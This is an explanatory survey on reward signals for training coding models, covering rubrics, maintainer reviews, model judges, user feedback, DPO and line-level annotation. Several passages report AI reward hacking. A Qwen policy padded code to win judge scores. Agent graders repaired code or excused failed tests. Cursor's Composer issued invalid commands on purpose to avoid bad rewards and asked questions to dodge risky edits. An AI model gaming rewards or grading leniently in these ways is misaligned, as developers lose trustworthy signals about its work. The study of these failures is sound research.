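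Like a test suite, a rubric can be gamed or can reject valid solutions. Lu and colleagues had each task's writer try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, then write a valid but unusual solution to see whether it failed. The writer also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Each task took more than 40 hours, or at least 6,000 hours for the whole benchmark. At that rate, the 3,521 tasks in Li and colleagues' training runs would take about 140,000 hours. Rubrics this careful are therefore practical for benchmarks and for small sets that calibrate a less labor-intensive judge, but hardly for a whole training collection.

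Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the task description reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a thorough change fixes it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models compared grew from 11 points to 28. Stricter criteria may explain only part of this, because the new tasks also require larger changes.

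A maintainer's past approval is a useful label, but it can also be wrong. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviewers often found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability in it.

### Asking maintainers whether they would merge a change

A maintainer can also give a single verdict on a change without a task-specific rubric. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such verdicts with test results. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or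 requested revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection (a fault in the core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality). They also estimated from 0 to 100% how close each change was to being acceptable, and rated their own confidence.

To measure how noisy these verdicts were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average across models, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it after.

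Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share g of good changes and a share b of bad ones, and m is the share they accept overall, the true share of good changes is

q = (m − b) / (g − b)

With m = 0.34, g = 0.68 and b = 0, q is 50%, as in METR's calculation. If maintainers also accepted one bad change in ten (b = 0.1), q would be 41%. The adjusted scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

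The maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes, and noise may not explain all of those rejections. The maintainers had no automated checks to rely on, and a project's standards can change over the years. Most of the rejected changes were probably close calls, because the maintainers rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. When METR repeated the comparison and counted any change rated above 80% as a pass, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests.

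The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest's changes, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that person's strictness. Anyone collecting merge decisions for training should give at least some changes in each project to two maintainers.

Recording the reasons for each verdict is also useful. A change with clumsy style and a change that doesn't work both get "request revisions", and an all-or-nothing reward would penalise them equally. With the reasons, a developer can treat functional faults as blockers and give style less weight.

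### Measuring agreement and drift

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of programs on which two raters give the same verdict, but that can look high by chance. If 90% of a policy's programs are wrong, a rater who rejects everything will agree with a perfect rater 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. The rater who rejects everything has pₒ = pₑ = 0.9 and so a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters and with graded scores.

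Raters can have a high kappa and still disagree about what is wrong with a program. One rater might reject `max_run` because line 2 starts `best` at 0, and another because line 3 starts `cur` at 0, which is harmless. Both label the program "wrong", although the second rater has misread the code. The label doesn't show which line each rater blamed, or whether they would have accepted a special case before line 7.

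Raters can also become stricter or more lenient over time. A developer can detect this drift by slipping the same few programs with known faults into each batch. For example, a rater who rejected the faulty `max_run` in the first week but passes it in the fifth is probably reading less carefully.

METR also checked whether maintainers judge an issue differently after seeing several attempts at it. Acceptance rose by 1.6 points from one batch to the next, with a standard error of 3.7. METR interprets this as no evidence of an effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of several points per batch, which could add up over a long project.

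### Handing the rubric to a model

Model judges come fairly close to people when the criterion is explicit. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, a model and a panel of experts agreed on 85.2% of decisions about whether a submission broke a stated requirement, with a kappa of 0.71. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of scripts that automate software projects on GitHub, two people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.82, while the best model judge agreed with the human labels at 0.70.

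Such a comparison matters because 0.70 would be excellent on a task where people reach only 0.65. A single average can also look good because most of the items were easy, so *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also reports agreement separately for items on which the human raters were united and items on which they were split.

The choice of model also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which smaller models often passed incorrect code and verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), which uses a model to grade code reviews, reports a kappa of 0.75 for its main judge but 0.62 in a check with a second judge.

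A judge can also rank models well and still be poor at scoring individual programs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, tested rubric judges on 671 web-development tasks with an average of 26 criteria each. The judges' rankings of eight models correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.90. On individual head-to-head comparisons, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judge whose rankings were closer to the human rankings agreed less often.

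Averaging a judge's scores over hundreds of tasks cancels many of the mistakes in them. In reinforcement learning, random mistakes also tend to cancel over many rollouts, but the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

The Qwen Team first trained a policy on scores from judges that looked at source code and screenshots. The policy wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores more than it improved the pages. The team then built a judge that evaluates the page in use. A model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recording and the code against a rubric. With this judge, the programs stayed about the same length and the policy did better on test tasks.

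When the Qwen Team had agents grade whole code repositories, the agents were lenient in several ways. Some only read the code, or ran a few trivial tests, and passed programs that looked plausible. Others repaired the code before grading it, or excused a failed test by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. A lenient grader could easily pass `max_run`, because it closely resembles a standard algorithm.

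Clearer instructions made the judge more accurate, up to a point. The team gave it up to four repositories per task and counted how often it picked the one that scored best on the original project's tests. This rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions of the prompt, then fell to 59.6% with a fifth version that had longer lists of rules. Because the judge's picks were compared with test results, these figures mainly measure how well it can stand in for missing tests, rather than how well it judges readability or design.

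The judge's scores helped modestly in choosing training examples. The Qwen Team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 attempts that the judge had rated highly, and it scored 23.5 on a repository-building benchmark, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of random attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts without any judging gave 24.8, so the judge mainly reduced training time.

### Learning from users' reactions

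People who use a coding assistant judge its work all day without being paid to. They accept a suggestion or ignore it, keep an edit or undo it, and complain when something breaks. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains on the simplest of these reactions. Its code editor suggests the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

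0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor sends each new version to users and collects their reactions within two hours, so the data come from nearly the same policy that it is about to update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

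The label depends on how the software records a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's, that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 15 seconds checking whether `max_run` handles negative numbers would therefore be recorded as rejecting it, while one who accepts it at a glance would cause the faulty code to be rewarded.

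Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on what users do after an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live comparison users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself improved. The agent also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written.

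Written replies carry more information than a key press. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a Qwen model label each reply from an engineer as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. The model had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and separately record whether the engineer's judgement was fair. If an engineer approves a function with an obvious bug, the reply counts as positive but unfair, and developers should not use the function as a good example.

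After the opening request in each conversation, 76.6% of user replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers seldom praised successful work and usually moved on to their next request, which the labelling rules count as neutral unless the user clearly builds on the previous result. If the team had counted neutral replies as positive, the positive share would have risen to about 80%, and work with faults the user hadn't noticed yet would have been labelled positive.

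Each negative label also has a reason. The table gives the reasons with invented replies to `max_run`.

| Reason | Share of negative labels | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | "It returns 0 for my list of losses." |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | "I wanted the run itself, not its sum." |
| Omission | 8.9% | "You left out the type hints I asked for." |
| Doing too much | 6.3% | "Put my other functions back as they were." |
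| Inefficiency | 4.9% | "Skip the explanation and give me the code." |
| Poor communication | 2.1% | "I can't follow your summary." |

According to the paper, 98.9% of the users' judgements were reasonable, and 60.8% of replies in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The same model labelled the replies, fairness and outcomes in one reading of each conversation, so the consistency of these labels is only weak evidence that they are correct. Having engineers label a sample independently would be a stronger check.

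The Qwen Team then used the labels for offline training on the recorded conversations, without sampling new rollouts. Their method, Span-KTO, treats each complete response S as a unit and measures how much likelier it has become since training began:

r(S) = Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π₀ is the model before training. For a response the user approved, the method minimises −σ(β(r(S) − z)), where z is a running average of r and β sets the strength of the preference. For a rejected response, the sign inside σ flips, so training makes the response less likely. Neutral responses get ordinary next-token training.

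Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of data. On an internal company benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, which may inflate them a little, but Span-KTO scored higher on all five benchmarks.

A simpler method only changes how much weight each response gets in ordinary training. Averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks, the model scored 41.8% with equal weights, 44.4% when rejected responses had a weight of 0.8, and 37.2% when they were dropped altogether. The Qwen Team concludes that rejected responses still contain a lot worth learning. A rejection covers the whole response, so a user who rejects `max_run` rejects six correct lines along with the faulty one.

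## Having people or models choose between programs

Suppose the user who rejected `max_run` had instead compared it with a copy that kept its six correct lines and changed only line 2. Choosing the copy would have pointed to the fault without anyone marking a line. But few pairs of programs are that similar, and a choice between two very different programs gives the model hardly more information than a rejection does.

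### Turning choices into training

To collect preference pairs, a developer samples several programs for each task, often from different models, drops duplicates and pairs up the rest. Four programs give six possible pairs. The judge, a person or a model, sees the two programs in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them, and picks the better one. The record should include which program came first, because judges often favour one position.

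The judge also needs a "both bad" option. If it prefers the faulty `max_run` to `return sum(nums)`, which is also wrong, a reward model can still use that preference because it has to rank wrong programs too. But training the policy directly on the preference may make it more likely to write the faulty function.

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons, turns choices into scores. It gives each program a score r and assumes that

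P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The loss that trained InstructGPT's reward model is the negative logarithm of this probability. If a reward model gives the faulty `max_run` a score of 0.4 and a corrected copy 1.4, it predicts a 73% chance that the copy will be chosen. If the copy is chosen, the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped and the copy was still chosen, the predicted chance would be 27%, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the scores would be about 2.7 times as large.

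Training depends only on the difference between the two programs' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing and the scores can drift. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of code reward models with an extra loss term that keeps the scores from growing large.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a program by how much likelier the policy has become to write it since training began, and minimises

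−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred program, y⁻ is the other one, π₀ is the policy before training, and β controls how far the policy may move from π₀. Before the first update both logarithms are 0, so the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after `best =`, π₀ gives `nums[0]` (treated as one token) a probability of 0.2 and `0` a probability of 0.6. If training changes these to 0.4 and 0.3 and leaves all other token probabilities unchanged, the logarithms become +0.69 for y⁺ and −0.69 for y⁻. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

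The loss can also fall while the correct program becomes rarer. If the two probabilities changed to 0.1 and 0.15 instead, the loss would be 0.659, still lower than at the start, even though the policy would write `nums[0]` half as often. A developer can guard against this by adding a term to the loss that raises the probability of the preferred program.

DPO takes little compute because it trains on a fixed collection of pairs and samples no new rollouts. But because the collection is fixed, the pairs gradually go out of date as the policy stops making the mistakes in them. A reward model can score new programs the policy writes, although it may become less accurate as those programs change.

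### Pairs that differ in one line

Each DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

β · w · [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ]

where w is the probability that the current scores give to the wrong choice. Consider the faulty `max_run` and a copy that starts `best` at the first number in the list.

```
2      best = 0          rejected
2      best = nums[0]    preferred
```

The two programs are identical up to `best =`, so the terms in the brackets for those tokens cancel exactly. The update begins at the first token that differs, where it makes `nums[0]` more likely and `0` less likely. Lines 3 to 7 have the same text in both programs but follow a different line 2, so their terms cancel only approximately. Most of the update applies to the fault. The `def` line gets no update, whereas the step-by-step version of GRPO penalises that line along with line 2.

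If the faulty function is instead paired with a correct program that adds up every possible run in two nested loops, the programs diverge soon after the `def` line. The update then penalizes everything in `max_run` from that point on, including the correct line 5. These errors tend to average out over many pairs, as they do with outcome rewards, but any one pair provides much less information about where the fault is.

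Reward models also benefit from pairs of similar programs. If the preferred program is also longer or has more comments, a reward model can learn to score programs by their length or number of comments. The two versions of `max_run` differ only in the starting value, so that is the only difference a reward model could learn from.

The location still depends on how the better copy fixes the bug. If that copy kept `best = 0` and handled all-negative lists just before line 7, the comparison would point there instead.

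Pairs from real use are rarely this close. For three collections of human choices, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports the median number of lines that would have to change to turn one candidate into the other. It was 5 for completions in a code editor, 9 for edits that a user requested and 123 for answers in a chat. Two chat answers typically differ in so many lines that a choice between them gives almost no clue about which line decided it.

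A developer who wants closer pairs can plant a bug in a correct program or repair a wrong one. *Focused-DPO* (2025) finds the beginning and end that a correct and an incorrect program share, and gives the part in between more weight in the loss. For the two versions of `max_run`, this would reduce the leftover noise from lines 3 to 7.

### Choices made by people

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from programmers at work. Its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. The extension randomises the order and waits until both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, and the system served more than 4.5 million suggestions,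 or nearly 400 for each vote.

Users picked the top completion 86% of the time. They took a median of 6 seconds to pick the top one and 9 seconds to pick the bottom one, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that the choice was not automatic. But the votes must still contain a lot of noise. Suppose some votes go to the top completion whatever it contains, and the rest go to the better completion, which is on top half the time. Then 72% of the votes would have to be of the first kind to produce the 86% figure, and the recorded choice would match the better completion only 64% of the time.

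Random order keeps this habit from favouring any one model, which is enough for a ranking. Someone training a reward model on the votes could also add a constant for the top position:

P(top wins) = σ( r(top) − r(bottom) + γ )

With γ = 1.8, the top one of two equally good completions has an 86% chance of being chosen. A vote for the bottom one then moves their scores about six times as far as a vote for the top one, which seems about right given how rarely users make the extra effort to choose it.

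The model ranking from these votes correlated at 0.62 with the ranking from coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat answers, but at 0.1 or lower with most test-based benchmarks. Programmers' choices evidently depend on much more than passing tests, and a preferred completion may well be wrong. The votes are also hard to reuse, because the code is private and the researchers have released only a small hand-checked sample.

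People who compare programs by reading them can miss faults that running them would expose. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs both programs and lets the user try the results, for example by playing two versions of a game. Users can edit the code before they vote for one program, a tie or "both bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. The site recorded 14,123 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user made at least two requests and ran the code. Some of these votes came from 15 volunteer experts, and the other participants received free use of the models instead of payment.

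Running the code doesn't guarantee a good test. A user who tries both versions of `max_run` on [1, 2, 3] gets 6 from each and has no reason to prefer either. Running the code probably helps most for web pages, games and diagrams, where many faults are visible on the screen.

### Pairs from models, tests and project histories

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to replace human choices with a model's. For each of 10,000 programming requests, it collected four answers from a pool of 14 models and had GPT-3.5 rate them on five qualities, including readability and efficiency. It then converted the ratings into preference pairs and used them to train a small code model with DPO. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models that developers now train, so the dataset is mainly of historical interest.

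Test results can also produce pairs without a judge. AceCoder, a 2025 project, had a model write tests for about 87,000 programming questions and built roughly 300,000 pairs from programs with different pass rates. It kept a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of the tests and led by more than 40 percentage points. A wide margin protects against bad tests, but it excludes some of the most useful pairs. The faulty `max_run` passes three of its four tests, so its pass rate is only 25 points below the corrected copy's. This rule would therefore discard the pair that isolates line 2.

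*CodeDPO* (2024) had a model write both programs and tests, then scored programs higher for passing high-scoring tests, and tests higher when high-scoring programs passed them. Paul and colleagues criticise such schemes as circular and prone to wrong tests. As with CURE, the programs and tests can share a misunderstanding, in which case CodeDPO would give correct programs lower scores.

Code completions often can't be run because the program is unfinished. For such cases, Masud and colleagues describe how aiXcoder-7B-v2's developers built artificial preference pairs from reference code and trained the model on them with DPO.

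The largest open collection takes many of its pairs from commits, which record a software project's code before and after a change. Paul and colleagues searched GitHub for single-file changes that established projects had merged and not undone. They kept only the changes that several models all classified as having one clear purpose, such as fixing a bug or closing a security hole, and used a model to write a matching request for each. They added pairs from programming contests and pairs made by using a model to insert bugs, bringing the total to more than 350,000.

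In the commit pairs, the judges are the programmers who accepted the change as part of their normal work. The two versions tend to share most of their code. A commit that starts `best` at `nums[0]` would produce the pair discussed above without taking any of annotators' time. But merged code can be faulty, as Cognition found when it replaced most of the merged solutions in its newer tasks.

### How accurate the reward models are

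Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. A reward model scores both programs and is right if the preferred one scores higher, so random scores would be right about 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models they tested, with the number of parameters in billions (B).

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Readability | Security |
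|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | 88.8% | 61.3% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM, 32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

Themis-RM has an advantage on this benchmark because the same process produced its training pairs and many of the benchmark pairs. It cannot simply have memorised those benchmark pairs, since its training commits are older and come from different projects. Most of the other models did much worse on commits than on contest problems, and few could tell a nearly correct program from a fully correct one, which a reward model would need to do for `max_run`.

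AceCodeRM, trained on AceCoder's test-based pairs, performs close to chance on readability and security. Training on correctness alone may not fully explain this, because an 8-billion-parameter model that Paul and colleagues trained only on their own correctness pairs still beat most existing reward models on the other qualities. They point out that programmers often tidy or speed up code in the same commit as a bug fix, so those pairs differ in more than correctness.

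These accuracies allow a rough comparison with tests. If a tie counts as half a correct ranking, the probability that a test suite ranks a correct program above a wrong one is the average of its true-pass and true-fail rates. For CodeContests-O this is about 90%, which is between the accuracies of the 70-billion-parameter reward models and Themis-RM. The figures come from different programs, so they don't show that Themis-RM could replace a good test suite. A policy can also raise a reward model's score by changing names or comments, which doesn't affect test results.

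Models are much less accurate at predicting choices that people made for their own reasons. On BigCodeReward, a benchmark made from the BigCodeArena votes, a judge predicts whether the user preferred the first program, the second or neither, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models as judges, first with the code alone and then with screenshots and other output. Adding the output made 13 of them more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The human voters had seen the programs run, so a judge with the same evidence should agree with them more often, and the result doesn't show whether votes cast after running the code are more correct.

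Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to raise these figures with written criteria in *CriterAlign*. A Qwen judge was 60.4% accurate with a single direct comparison of the two programs, but only 48.1% to 55.0% accurate when it scored each program separately on a list of criteria. Comparing the two programs on each criterion raised accuracy to 61.8%. The full method, which also gives the judge notes on where its earlier choices differed from people's, reached 66.3%. With the newer Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the full method raised accuracy from 57.7% to 64.5%. Separate scores often hide small differences, so a developer who wants preference pairs from a rubric should probably have the judge apply it to both programs at once.

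People also disagree on some of these choices. Mittal and colleagues had annotators make 30 of the users' choices again from each of their three collections. The annotators' majority choice matched the original user's in 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits. With 30 examples, each figure could easily be off by 15 points. Still, a judge that matched 90% of such choices would probably be fitting the habits of particular users.

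### What sways the judges

Mittal and colleagues asked 11 language-model judges about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Among the choices that stayed the same, the best judge matched the user 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat answers and 56% on edits. Many choices didn't stay the same. Atla Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model built for judging, matched the user on 67.4% of its consistent chat choices, but its accuracy was only 24.4% when changed or invalid answers counted as wrong. This implies that it answered consistently on only about 36% of the pairs.

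Judging each pair again with the two programs in reverse order doubles the number of judgments, but it identifies choices that depend on position. *CriterAlign* applies this check to each criterion separately and drops only the criteria on which the judge's preference changes, which added one point to its accuracy. A reward model that scores one program at a time is not affected by order.

Style is harder to control. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave judges correct and incorrect solutions to beginner contest problems, then edited the code without changing what it does. Adding the comment "correct code" cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect Java programs from 84.8% to 65.5%. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct ones from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing variable names with long random strings made several judges more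 willing to pass wrong code. Telling the judges to write test cases first did not remove these effects. The models are old and judged one program at a time, so the effects may differ in size for today's judges. The test is easy to repeat on new judges.

Instructions to the judge can have similar effects. *Bias in the Loop* added an irrelevant cue favouring one option to the prompts for code comparisons. Accuracy tended to rise when the cue favoured the right answer and fall when it favoured the wrong one. With a distracting cue, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

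If only correctness matters, a developer can strip the comments and standardise the variable names before the judge sees the code, though this would ruin a judgement of readability. Length needs a different check. Mittal and colleagues found that judges of chat answers preferred longer explanations of code, while people preferred shorter ones. A developer can compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. If the judge is much more accurate when the longer answer is better, it is rewarding length, and a policy trained on its choices will probably become wordier.

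A model may also favour programs it wrote itself. *CriterAlign* lists this self-preference among the known biases of model judges, though how strongly it affects choices between programs is uncertain. As a precaution, Zhuo and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of an automatic ranking that it judged.

Hiding the author's name is unlikely to remove this bias, because the misunderstanding that led a model to write the faulty `max_run` would also lead it to choose that version over the corrected copy. A judge from a different model family is less likely to share the misunderstanding. To measure the bias, developers can use programs that tests have already shown to be right or wrong. They pair a wrong program the judge wrote with a correct one it didn't write, and show the same pairs to that judge and to judges from other families. If the first judge picks the wrong program more often than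 equally accurate judges do, it is probably favouring its own work.

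## Marking faulty lines by hand

A preference pair can locate a fault in line 2 of `max_run` only if the two programs differ in little else. An annotator who marks faulty lines doesn't need a second program and can locate the fault in any function they understand. However, getting different annotators to mark the same lines is difficult.

### Rules for annotators

A line of code is an instruction, so it can't be true or false by itself. Whether `best = 0` is wrong depends on the task and on the rest of the program. Annotators can call a line wrong if the smallest repair of the program changes or removes it. The annotator writes that repair, runs the tests on it and marks the lines it changed or removed. This takes longer than marking alone, but it exposes bad guesses, because an annotator who blames the 0 in line 3 will find that changing it makes no difference.

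By this definition, the fault in `max_run` is in line 2, because changing one value is a smaller repair than adding a special case before line 7. The table gives rules for more complicated cases. Its first two examples start from a version of `max_run` in which line 2 is correct.

| Situation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code is missing | Mark the gap where it belongs | Without line 6, the function always returns its starting value, although every remaining line is right |
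| One fault covers several lines | Mark them all and give them one fault number | `min` instead of `max` in both line 5 and line 6 |
| A sound line handles a wrong value | Leave it unmarked | Line 7 returns whatever `best` holds |
| A line looks odd but does no harm | Leave it unmarked | `cur = 0` in line 3 |
| The task is unclear | Mark the line "unsure" and report the task | The statement doesn't say whether a run may be empty |

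*BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology lab protocols step by step, likewise allows several steps in one protocol to be marked wrong, but it doesn't count a step as wrong just because an earlier one was.

Sometimes two repairs are equally small. In *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, Wong and Tan (2025) illustrate their annotation tool with a faulty function for finding the highest common factor of two numbers.

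```
1  def hcf(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
3          c = a
4          b = a % b
5          a = b
6      return a
```

Line 4 overwrites `b` before line 5 can copy its old value, so the function returns 0 unless `b` was initially 0. The reference solution changes line 3 to `c = b` and line 5 to `a = c`. A programmer could also keep line 3, change line 4 to `a = b` and change line 5 to `b = c % b`. Each repair changes two lines, but they have only line 5 in common. Two annotators who fully understand the fault could therefore disagree about whether to mark line 3 or line 4.

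A developer can settle these ties with a fixed rule, such as preferring the repair that starts earlier, but it is probably better for annotators to record both repairs when they notice them. Training could then penalise line 5 fully and lines 3 and 4 less.

### Human step labels in mathematics

The main precedent for line labels comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in a model's solutions to difficult maths problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers first trained the model to put each step on its own line, so the annotators didn't have to decide where a step began.

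Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was hard to classify, for example because it was valid but unhelpful. Developers can later count neutral labels as either positive or negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle category for steps that are correct but redundant, and a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good.

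The annotators stopped at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues point out that anyone who checks a solution without an answer key has to find its first mistake, so recording the position takes little extra work. Stopping early suits mathematics better than code, because a calculation that continues from a false equation is usually worthless, whereas lines 3 to 7 of `max_run` are sound and belong in the repaired function. If annotators of code do stop early, the developer should treat the remaining lines as unlabelled rather than correct.

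Lightman and colleagues also preferred to label convincing wrong answers, which were solutions that their current reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the annotators, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The equivalent for code is a program that a reward model scores highly but that fails the tests. `max_run` would be a good candidate, while `return sum(nums)` is too obviously wrong to improve the reward model much.

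To compare step labels with final-answer labels, the researchers trained a reward model on each and had both models choose the best of 100 solutions to recent science and maths exam questions. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two training sets contained different solutions, which may explain part of the gap. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where a large reward model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions.

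None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that step labels train better reward models for mathematics, but they don't show how much the labels would improve a policy.

### Combining the marks of several annotators

Even with good rules, annotators make mistakes, so it helps to have several people mark each program. Wong and Tan's system, cRLHF, gives more weight to the marks of reliable annotators. Each annotator marks every line as right (ε = +1) or wrong (ε = −1). Annotator i has a reliability pᵢ, the probability that one of their marks is correct. If annotators make their mistakes independently and a line is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone votes, Bayes' theorem gives

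logit P(line is right) = Σᵢ εᵢ · logit(pᵢ)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), also known as the log-odds. Suppose three annotators mark line 2 of `max_run`, and only the most reliable one notices the fault.

| Reliability | Mark on line 2 | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wrong | −2.20 |
| 0.7 | Right | +0.85 |
| 0.6 | Right | +0.41 |
| | Total | −0.94 |

Converting −0.94 back to a probability gives a 0.28 chance that the line is right. cRLHF counts a line as right only if this probability exceeds 0.5, so line 2 counts as wrong, although a simple majority vote would have counted it as right.

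The even starting odds strongly affect the result. Six of the seven lines in `max_run` are right, and most lines in most programs probably are too. Starting from a probability of 6/7 instead adds 1.79 to the sum, and the same three votes then give a 0.70 chance that line 2 is right. cRLHF correctly marks line 2 as faulty partly because it starts with too low a probability that each line is right, which will also lead it to mark correct lines as faulty elsewhere.

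The independence assumption can also fail. If three annotators with reliabilities of 0.7 all overlook the word "non-empty" and mark line 2 as right, the formula gives a 0.93 chance that the line is right, although all three votes come from the same misreading.

A single reliability figure also doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms. As with test suites, measuring two rates is more informative: how often an annotator marks faulty lines "wrong", and how often they mark sound lines "wrong". If an annotator marks half of all faulty lines and 2% of sound ones "wrong", that mark multiplies the odds of a fault by 25, while a "right" mark only roughly halves them.

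### Measuring reliability with hidden checks

To estimate reliability, Wong and Tan used the first 19 questions as hidden checks. The system already knew which lines were wrong, but the annotators didn't know that it was testing them. After each mark, the system updates the annotator's reliability from p to p′:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + λ · μ · logit(p̄)

Here μ is +1 for a correct mark and −1 for an incorrect one, λ is a constant that Wong and Tan set to 1, and p̄ is the system's confidence in the answer. For the hidden checks, they set p̄ to 1.

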